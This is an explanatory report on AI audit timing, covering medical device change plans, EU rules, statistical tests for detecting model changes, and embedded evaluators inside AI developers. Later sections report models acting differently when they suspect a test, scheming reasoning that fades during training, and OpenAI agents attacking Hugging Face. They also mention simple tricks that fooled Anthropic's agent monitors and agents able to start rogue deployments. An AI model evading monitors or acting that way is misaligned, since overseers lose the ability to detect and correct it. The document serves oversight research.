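Even when a system is measured continuously, someone has to decide when an auditor must repeat the full audit. One view is that an audit should expire as soon as the system changes materially, rather than on a fixed date. Suppose an auditor examines a hiring tool in February and the vendor replaces the model in March. Under an annual rule, employers could rely for eleven more months on an audit of a model they no longer use. If the vendor instead left the tool unchanged for three years, the second and third annual audits would mostly repeat the first.

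An audit can stop being valid even if the software hasn't changed. Benbouzid and colleagues want auditors to set the conditions for the next audit when they report on the current one. A condition can be a date or an event, such as use of the system in a new social context or an accumulation of complaints. ETSI's triggers are similar, except that the audited company sets them.

The developer usually knows about a change before anyone else and often has an incentive to call it minor. Medical device regulators deal with this by having the developer describe its changes in advance.

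### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months might have to apply each time. A predetermined change control plan lets the company ask for permission for changes in advance, as part of its application for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the 2025 version keeps them.

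The first part describes each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The company states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, the company might retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patients, support another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age.

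The second part is the protocol for making the changes, which covers the data, retraining, tests and release of the update, including how users will learn about it. The company sets the pass marks beforehand. It should test the model on data not used in training, generally from different hospitals.

In the third part, the company assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says the company should compare the original device with versions that each include only one change, and discuss the cumulative effect of all the changes.

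If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the company records it and releases the update without a new application. If the change fails a test, or the company departs from the protocol, the company will probably have to apply again before releasing the update. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, so a significant change needs an application but a minor one may not. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. A company that sells a device in breach of its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

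The FDA reviews a company's procedure for making changes instead of each change. When the company next applies, the agency wants to know how the current version performs, but it does not intend to reassess changes that followed the procedure. This saves work for both sides, but a weakness in the procedure can affect every version the company releases under it.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". The FDA's original order authorising the device is dated 12 January 2024 (FDA, 2024).

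The FDA set out its reservations in *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. The scans in Imvaria's study dated from 2005 to 2018, and the agency disagreed with the study's main measures of success. It expected a small benefit, rated the uncertainty as high, and required a further study on modern scans after launch.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that Imvaria made under a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model, with a different architecture, that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can forcibly breathe out), and it combines the two models' results. If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1. Many auditors would call this a material change, but it needed no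 new application because the plan allowed for it.

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, of whom 83 had IPF. Version 1 had found 34 of the 83 (41.0 percent), and version 2 found 37 (44.6 percent). Among the 217 patients without the disease, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The plan required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both at finding the disease and at avoiding false alarms. It did not require an improvement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, well above −10, so version 2 passed. Version 2 also had to find more than 30 percent of cases and correctly clear more than 80 percent of patients without the disease, the thresholds from the original study.

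This is good evidence that the update did not make Fibresolve much worse for these 300 patients. It provides little evidence about modern scans, which were the FDA's main concern, because the patients were the same. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent study of new patients. Reusing the same patients would become a bigger problem if Imvaria tested many candidate versions on them, because the company could choose a version that happened to suit those patients.

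The details of the plan are also hard to check. The FDA's summary of the original authorisation does not mention a plan, so the public evidence comes from a paper by researchers, including Imvaria staff. The guidance issued later in 2024 recommends that such summaries describe the planned changes and the tests.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices authorised by the FDA have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had one. The *2025 Year in Review* by Innolitics, a consultancy that works with device makers, counts 30 of 295 (10 percent) for 2025. The firm's *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts another 12 authorisations that referred to a plan, including one that referred to a plan the FDA had already cleared.

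These counts total about 70, excluding 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA had authorised AI devices 1,614 times by June 2026. Most of those decisions, however, came before the 2024 guidance. In a study covered by RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a missed opportunity to improve devices.

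It is unclear whether any of these plans permits learning in use, because the counts do not separate plans for automatic updates from plans under which staff retrain and test each version, as Imvaria's did. The counts are therefore evidence that the FDA accepts planned updates, but not that it has accepted a device whose policy changes while doctors are using it. The FDA's guidance does mention devices that adapt continuously to new data, and it says the agency "will consider" plans for automatic changes. It advises companies to set limits on what such changes can do and to discuss them with the agency first.

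### The European Union's rules on change

The EU's AI Act also allows providers to plan changes in advance. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements. Some need an outside body to carry out the assessment, but providers of hiring tools do it themselves.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

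For example, a provider could document that its hiring tool will update itself weekly from recruiters' decisions, and that the provider will withdraw any version with an impact ratio below 0.85. An update that lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.90 would fall within the plan. If the provider started using the tool to choose employees for redundancy, the tool would need a new assessment because its purpose had changed.

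The provider might also write only that the tool will keep learning from recruiters' decisions. That description would cover almost any change, so an assessor could not tell how the tool might behave a year later. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. The act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification.

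The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rough test, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much the modification changes the model's behavior. A short training run could remove a model's refusals to help with weapons while using far less than a third of the original computing power.

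The act also limits how long certificates issued by outside bodies last, to at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and four years for other high-risk uses. The body can renew a certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it early if the system no longer meets the requirements. Providers must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, which can reveal unplanned changes.

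Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to know how providers will interpret the exception for learning systems.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update can require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose model never changes. The reform would introduce change control plans like the FDA's, but these would help only with changes the manufacturer could foresee. A strict rule on new audits can keep audit findings valid for longer by discouraging updates, including those that would have made the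 device more accurate.

### Matching audits to the rate of change

A developer of general-purpose models could hardly list its changes in advance as Imvaria did, because it often learns what a new model can do only after training it. For these companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing each part of the company and its systems as often as that part changes. It says a finding about a frontier AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, while findings about the company that runs it can stay accurate much longer.

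Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, security and incident handling once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger a review of whether the company had applied its safeguards and made sound decisions about risk. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the deployed model's responses, its settings and how people use it. A lead auditor would combine the evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that the rate of change should not be the only consideration, since a slow change can still carry a large risk.

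Under this scheme, the April 2025 update to ChatGPT would have triggered a review because it was a release. The software should also have detected the new system prompt that OpenAI wrote a few days later. The audit would cover harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, so the auditors would at least have had a reason to look at how the model treated vulnerable users.

They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and to state which changes count as material. If a condition no longer held, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. A customer could then find out in May whether a certificate from January still applied, which readers of New York's bias audits could not do. The company would tell the auditors about changes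 in advance, and the auditors would try not to overreact to minor ones.

Certificates in aviation and information security already depend on the holder continuing to meet the requirements. But companies update AI systems far more often than most regulated products, and the effects of an update can be subtle or appear gradually. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. Their scheme cannot work without a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to matter, even if each certificate lists its conditions.

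### Deciding which changes are material

A rule that requires a new audit after any large update can easily miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 when the auditor tests it, and its certificate requires a new audit if an update lowers the ratio by more than 0.03. The vendor then releases eight updates that each lower the ratio by 0.02. None of them requires a new audit, but together they lower the ratio to 0.79.

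| Update | Impact ratio | Change from previous version | Change from audited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (audited) | 0.95 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.91 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.79 | −0.02 | −0.16 |

None of the updates requires a new audit, yet the tool fails the four-fifths rule after the eighth. If the certificate required each version to be compared with the audited one instead, the second update would trigger an audit.

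This could also happen with Fibresolve. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as comparing a new version with both the original and the previous version, which were the same for version 2. For version 4, the choice of comparison would matter. Suppose versions 3 and 4 each found 4 percentage points fewer cases than the version before. If the statistical uncertainty were about the same as in the first comparison, the lower end of each confidence interval would be around −9. Both versions would then pass a comparison with their predecessor, even though version 4 would find 8 percentage points fewer cases than version 2.

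Fixed minimums provide some protection. Fibresolve also has to find significantly more than 30 percent of cases. At the 5 percent significance level, that means about 33 of 83 patients. Version 4 would find only about 30 and would fail. The protection is weaker for devices far above the minimum. A device that found 90 percent of cases could become much less accurate before it failed a 30 percent minimum.

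A very low threshold for auditing again would cause false alarms. If the auditor measured the hiring tool's impact ratio on 1,000 applicants from each group, chance alone could easily move the result by 0.05. Testing the old and new versions on the same applicants would reduce this noise, but those applicants would have to resemble the ones the tool currently screens.

Changes can also interact, as OpenAI believes they did in its April 2025 update. For example, giving a model access to a company's email might be safe while a filter blocks suspicious instructions, and loosening the filter might be safe while the model cannot send email. An auditor who assessed the two changes separately could approve both, even though they might be unsafe together. This is a good reason for the FDA to consider cumulative effects. But ten possible changes produce 1,023 combinations, so a developer can test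 only some of them in advance.

If the developer decides whether a change requires a new audit, it can save the cost of one by calling the change minor, much as New York employers could decide that the law did not cover their tools. An auditor has less reason to call a change minor, but may profit from more audits. It helps to write down the criteria before either side knows what the next change will be, and to have the developer record even the changes it considers minor, so that the auditor can later assess their combined effect.

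For a system that keeps learning while in use, both the FDA's plans and the EU's exception make it possible to assess the learning procedure and its limits instead of every version. The auditor would then have to return when the system went outside those limits or the developer changed the reward.

### Detecting changes from outside

All these rules depend on the auditor finding out about the change. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its responses, and the provider may not announce every update. To detect a change, the customer has to compare the distributions of many answers collected at different times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question even if nothing has changed.

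Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for checking whether the model a provider is currently serving differs from a reference model. The tester gives both models the same set of prompts and compares their responses. If the reference model's parameters are public, the tester can run it independently. Otherwise, an auditor could save responses on the day of the audit and use those as the reference.

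The test calculates how similar the responses are within each collection and between the two. Let *x* and *x′* be responses from the reference model, *y* and *y′* responses from the current one, and *k* a measure of how similar two responses are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Suppose the prompt asks whether to interview a certain candidate, and let *k* be 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. On the day of the audit, the model answers yes 70 percent of the time, so two answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Three months later it answers yes 50 percent of the time, so two new answers agree with probability 0.50. An old answer and a new one also agree with probability 0.50. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 · 0.50 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the model still answered yes 70 percent of the time.

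With only a few answers, chance alone can produce a discrepancy above 0. To estimate how large a discrepancy to expect from chance, the tester can repeatedly mix the two collections, split them at random and recalculate the discrepancy. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95 percent of the recalculated ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. For longer responses, the tester can measure similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same character.

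Gao and colleagues tried the method on models that they had deliberately altered. With an average of ten responses per prompt, its median chance of detecting the change was 77.4 percent. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the services produced a different distribution of responses from that of the model Meta had released. A provider may run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, or make a mistake in its software, so the result doesn't prove that the providers deceived anyone. But a customer of one of these eleven services who relied on an audit of the original model would have been using a system that behaved differently from the one audited.

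Later work has made detection more sensitive. Some services report the probability the model gave to each token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, from 2025, describes a test that averages these probabilities for a single token of output and could detect one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many services do not provide the probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also from 2025, found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle changes, or a provider that substitutes another model for some requests.

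A test that can detect a single training step will also detect many changes that do not matter, so a positive result should not automatically end a certificate. It would make more sense for the auditor to repeat the original audit's tests on the current model and compare the results with the criteria. If a hiring model's wording changed but it still selected the same candidates, a finding about its impact ratio could remain valid.

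The comparison also can't detect a change in the applicants, because the tester keeps sending the same prompts. A rule that requires a new audit when the system changes therefore also needs to set an expiry date for each audit or require measuring the applicants themselves.

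## The case for placing evaluators inside AI developers

Customers can detect that a model has changed by comparing its answers over time, but they usually cannot tell why. They also cannot use this method to study models the developer has not released. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at the developer, usually in its offices, and has access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. Supporters argue that some serious risks arise before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally, and that these risks depend on how the company supervises its models.

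### What a test of the finished model can miss

In most outside tests of frontier models, the developer gives evaluators internet access to a nearly finished checkpoint, and they give it questions or tasks and study the results. These tests can show whether a model is able to help with hacking or biology, but evaluators often have to hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

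More time with the final model would not reveal problems that are visible only earlier in training. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (appearing to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal), argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess that risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear, because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently.

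Proponents cite OpenAI's o3. Early in one stage of RL training, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test about 2 percent of the time, and this later rose to over 20 percent. If further training taught such a model to stop mentioning tests, an evaluator with only the final checkpoint would see a low figure and could not tell whether the model had stopped suspecting tests or only stopped writing about them.

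Errors in training can be equally hard to see. Anthropic has reported that a technical mistake made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a reward instead of reflecting what it is doing. Software that monitors the model by reading its reasoning then becomes less reliable, even if the model's answers look the same.

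O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can also recognise tests, and that some behave better in them. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. But working inside the developer does not solve this problem by itself. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments by the nonprofit Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees, and a model might take an embedded evaluator for one. However, an embedded evaluator can also read records of the model's ordinary work, which nobody set up as a test.

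### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of embedding most often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test of their hacking ability. The monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved, so they missed the attack. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agents' activity goes unmonitored, but even a gap that small can include the most dangerous work.

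A test of the final checkpoint could have shown that the models were able to carry out such an attack. With the right simulation, it might also have shown that they were willing to. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, trained to seek rewards, that readily joined a simulated version of the attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not found severe misalignment. The result therefore depends on whether the evaluator thinks of a suitable scenario.

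Testing the model alone could not have revealed the weak containment or the missing monitors, because both were flaws in OpenAI's systems. Outside testing would probably also have come too late, since it usually begins when a model is almost ready for release. An embedded evaluator who checked which tests the monitors covered could have found the gap beforehand, though nobody can know whether an evaluator would have looked there.

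### The September 2026 commitments

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly and that embedded evaluators check whether they do. He committed Anthropic to hosting such a team whatever other companies did. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops, continuing access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings.

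OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit their companies to anything. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. That pledge is weaker than Amodei's because a company could meet it with an ordinary test of a finished model.

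### GovAI's proposal

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published their proposal on 21 September. They set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three areas |
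| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Until continuous work is possible, on a schedule and after certain events |
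| What terms apply? | Access, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody formally; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time the government if they fail to act |

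The three priority areas all concern how developers use AI in their own work. The first is monitoring, where evaluators would check whether the software watches the riskiest agents, recognises harmful behaviour and alerts someone in time. In work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, monitors caught 80 percent of misbehaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52 percent when they could not. Even a correct alert comes too late to prevent harm if nobody reads it until the agent has finished.

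Security controls are meant to contain an agent when monitoring fails. Evaluators would test whether agents can escape their environments, and whether each agent has only the tools, data and computing power its task requires. To assess alignment, they would examine models during training and use, and ask whether current training methods are likely to work on the models of three, six and twelve months from now. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment of security controls so far, and they expect companies to be reluctant to allow one because the details are so sensitive.

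Proponents of embedded evaluators want continuous assessment because developers keep changing their internal systems, so a finding about monitoring can soon be out of date. They use "continuous" to mean that people are always present, whereas continuous auditing means automated measurement. The two could work together, since an embedded evaluator could check whether the company's monitoring software still works after each change.

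Quarterly reports would leave the public with older information than the evaluators have. If a company switched off a monitor the day after a report appeared, the evaluators might notice within a day, but outsiders could wait three months to learn of it. The proposal lets evaluators raise a serious concern with the company immediately. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it intends to follow and report its progress.

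### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research proposes a narrower review, which it calls a training-run assessment. Evaluators would study the later stages of training before a release, including intermediate checkpoints, RL tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Outsiders could carry out the whole assessment or try to verify safety claims the developer has already made.

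Verifying a claim means looking for evidence that would prove it wrong. Suppose a developer claims that none of its 100,000 RL tasks reward cheating. One confirmed example would refute the claim, but an evaluator who found none in a random sample of 300 tasks would have only limited evidence for it. If 1 percent of the tasks rewarded cheating, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evaluator could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 1,000 tasks reward cheating, but not that none do.

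This approach gives evaluators a clear question and may require less access than GovAI's. The developer could begin by running the evaluators' tests on its own checkpoints. But the approach depends on what the developer has claimed. OpenAI could have made accurate claims about its training without saying which tests its monitors covered. This is why Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look more widely and find problems nobody has thought to make a claim about.

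Apollo intends to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it would gain work and influence if they became standard. The o3 figures partly support its argument by showing that a model's behaviour can change considerably during training, but they do not measure how often such changes lead to harm that a test of the final model would miss.

### What evaluators have tried

METR has gradually gained more access to developers. In 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and, according to that review, used unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This went further than testing a model, but METR was not embedded in the company.

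Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, the report covers only four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it in May.

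The first embedded pilot took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that some activity escaped monitoring and that simple tricks could reliably fool the monitors. METR (2026) says that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model, and that Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. The public has seen only a shorter account and so cannot judge most of the evidence.

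The pilot is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can find faults the developer has missed. METR thought one of these faults would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. But the pilot involved one evaluator at one company, and it did not examine whether staff acted on the monitors' alerts.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, carried out the next embedded assessment at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They reviewed roughly 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message boards, using AI systems that were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity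 was missing from the records. Their report therefore provides useful evidence about the agents' behaviour, but much less about OpenAI's systems. Because the assessment took place after the attack, it also cannot show that embedding evaluators prevents incidents.

Anthropic has begun to keep its September promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. SecureBio, at the lowest level, reviews part of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR, at the highest level, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

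This arrangement goes well beyond the three-week pilot, but it is too early to know what METR will find or how Anthropic will respond. OpenAI had only promised an equivalent arrangement at that time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### California's proposals

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom appointed four experts to report by November on whether the most powerful AI developers should have to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should set standards for AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors.

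California published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says companies should have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would require outsiders to examine models much earlier than most do now, but the announcement does not say they must work inside the company. Embedded evaluators could verify models throughout training more easily, but lawmakers could also allow a series of separate visits or remote tests.

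The recommendations would give the state more control over evaluators. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, which currently choose their own. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

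### Access to people and systems

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can do nothing with a million documents unless they can also talk to staff. GovAI's proposal addresses this objection by including interviews, meetings and internal messages. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR also wants developers to allow private interviews, which could help because employees may say less in front of a manager.

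Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR. Charnock and colleagues would let developers refuse a request for access only if they gave the evaluators a specific reason. This is a sensible rule, but the evaluators would lack the information even so.

Access is also of little use without enough qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Six people cannot do that at a company the size of Anthropic. NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase these organisations' capacity, but in the meantime embedded work may take staff away from other evaluations.

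### Confidentiality

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets or security details, including things they overhear in the office. The evaluators' own security is a reasonable concern. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Supporters say that working on site can be safer than working remotely. An evaluator on a company laptop does not need to take sensitive files out of the building, and the company can log what they open. It can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk in some respects than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

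However, evaluators who use company laptops may expose their tests to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions. A developer that saw the questions could train a model to answer them, and good results would no longer mean much. The agreement therefore has to protect the evaluators' tests as well as the developer's systems.

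### The right to publish

Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to become a political and commercial matter. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

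The October terms partly address this objection. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Readers would at least know that something was missing and that METR considered it important. They still could not judge the dispute themselves, because information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

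GovAI's proposal says evaluators should keep editorial control, but it also suggests that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company could use such a clause to suppress a damaging report, much as some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

Evaluators might also soften their own findings, even if nothing is redacted. Edwards calls seating evaluators alongside the company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators may come to see the staff as friends. Evaluators also depend on the company for access. A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should regularly review embedded evaluators' findings. Other industries' experience with resident inspectors can help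 to assess this safeguard.

Commercial ties make the problem worse. Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, but the two companies also invest together in a centre that develops products based on Claude. If the state assigned evaluators, as California may do, companies would be less able to choose friendly ones.

### The weight of findings in decisions

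A developer can carry on even after an evaluator finds and publishes a serious fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal safety processes and governance, not a replacement. Under GovAI's proposal, the evaluators can go to the board but cannot stop a training run or a release. By contrast, OpenAI's new procedure for safety cases before training gives several of its own leaders a veto.

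Charnock and colleagues rely on accountability instead. A named senior employee would have to respond to each finding, the public would see which recommendations the company rejected, and eventually evaluators could take unresolved concerns to a government body. This would make a warning harder to ignore than the one two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face attack. If that account is right, the executives went ahead despite the warning, so better information alone would not have been enough.

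California's plan would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Officials would need reliable evidence to act quickly, and embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders who had it.

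## How long audit findings stay true

The choice between snapshot and continuous auditing depends partly on how quickly findings go out of date. If most findings stay true for years, an annual audit is frequent enough, and evaluators who stay at the developer all year will rarely see one go out of date. But most of the findings in an annual report will be wrong for most of the year if they typically stay true for only a month.

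### The arithmetic of audit intervals

Suppose material changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and the auditor returns every *T* years. The probability that no change has arrived by time *t* after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval gives the share of the time for which the latest finding is still true:

share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Audit interval | 1 change a year | 4 changes a year | 12 changes a year |
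|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| Quarterly | 88% | 63% | 32% |
| Monthly | 96% | 85% | 63% |

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Not every update makes a given finding false, but four material changes a year is a plausible figure for a chatbot. At that rate, going from one audit a year to four raises the share of time a finding is true from 25 to 63 percent, and going from four to twelve raises it only to 85 percent. For a finding to be true 90 percent of the time, the auditor would have to return about every 20 days.

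The formula comes from work on search engines, which keep copies of web pages and must revisit the originals to check for changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina derived it in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* for pages revisited at fixed intervals. They also collected data from 270 websites for more than four months and found that random arrivals described the changes well. If an auditor instead visits at random times, averaging four visits a year, the share falls to 1 / (1 + rT), which is 50 percent at four changes a year instead of 63 percent.

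Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that revisiting a page more often because it changes more often can be a mistake. Suppose an auditor can do ten audits a year, split between a system that changes once a year and one that changes nine times. If the auditor audits the first system once and the second nine times, each finding is true 63 percent of the time. With five audits each, the figures are 91 and 46 percent, which average 69 percent. Findings about the faster system go out of date so quickly that some of its audits would be more useful on the slower one. This complicates the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to audit each part of a company as often as it changes. The faster system may still deserve more audits, though, if its failures are more dangerous.

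All these figures depend on changes being independent of each other and arriving at a constant average rate. If a vendor releases a new version on the first day of every quarter, an auditor who comes the next day can have a true finding nearly all the time with the same four audits. The formula also treats a finding as false from the first material change until the next audit, though a later change could make it true again.

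The calculation assumes that the audit is correct and takes no time. With quarterly audits and four changes a year, if the report appears a month after the auditor collected the evidence, the latest published finding is true only 45 percent of the time. The most important assumption is that someone knows *r*, which differs for every finding because a change that doubles a chatbot's flattery may not affect its accuracy in chemistry.

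### A bias test repeated over 13 months

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Facchini, who had them act as venture capitalists. Each prompt described a startup and its founder, and the model had to decide whether to invest and how many euros. In the main test, the startup was always the same AI tool for learning languages. The founder's name suggested a gender and one of six origins. The founder had studied at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The test used 216 different founders, and each run presented every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls.

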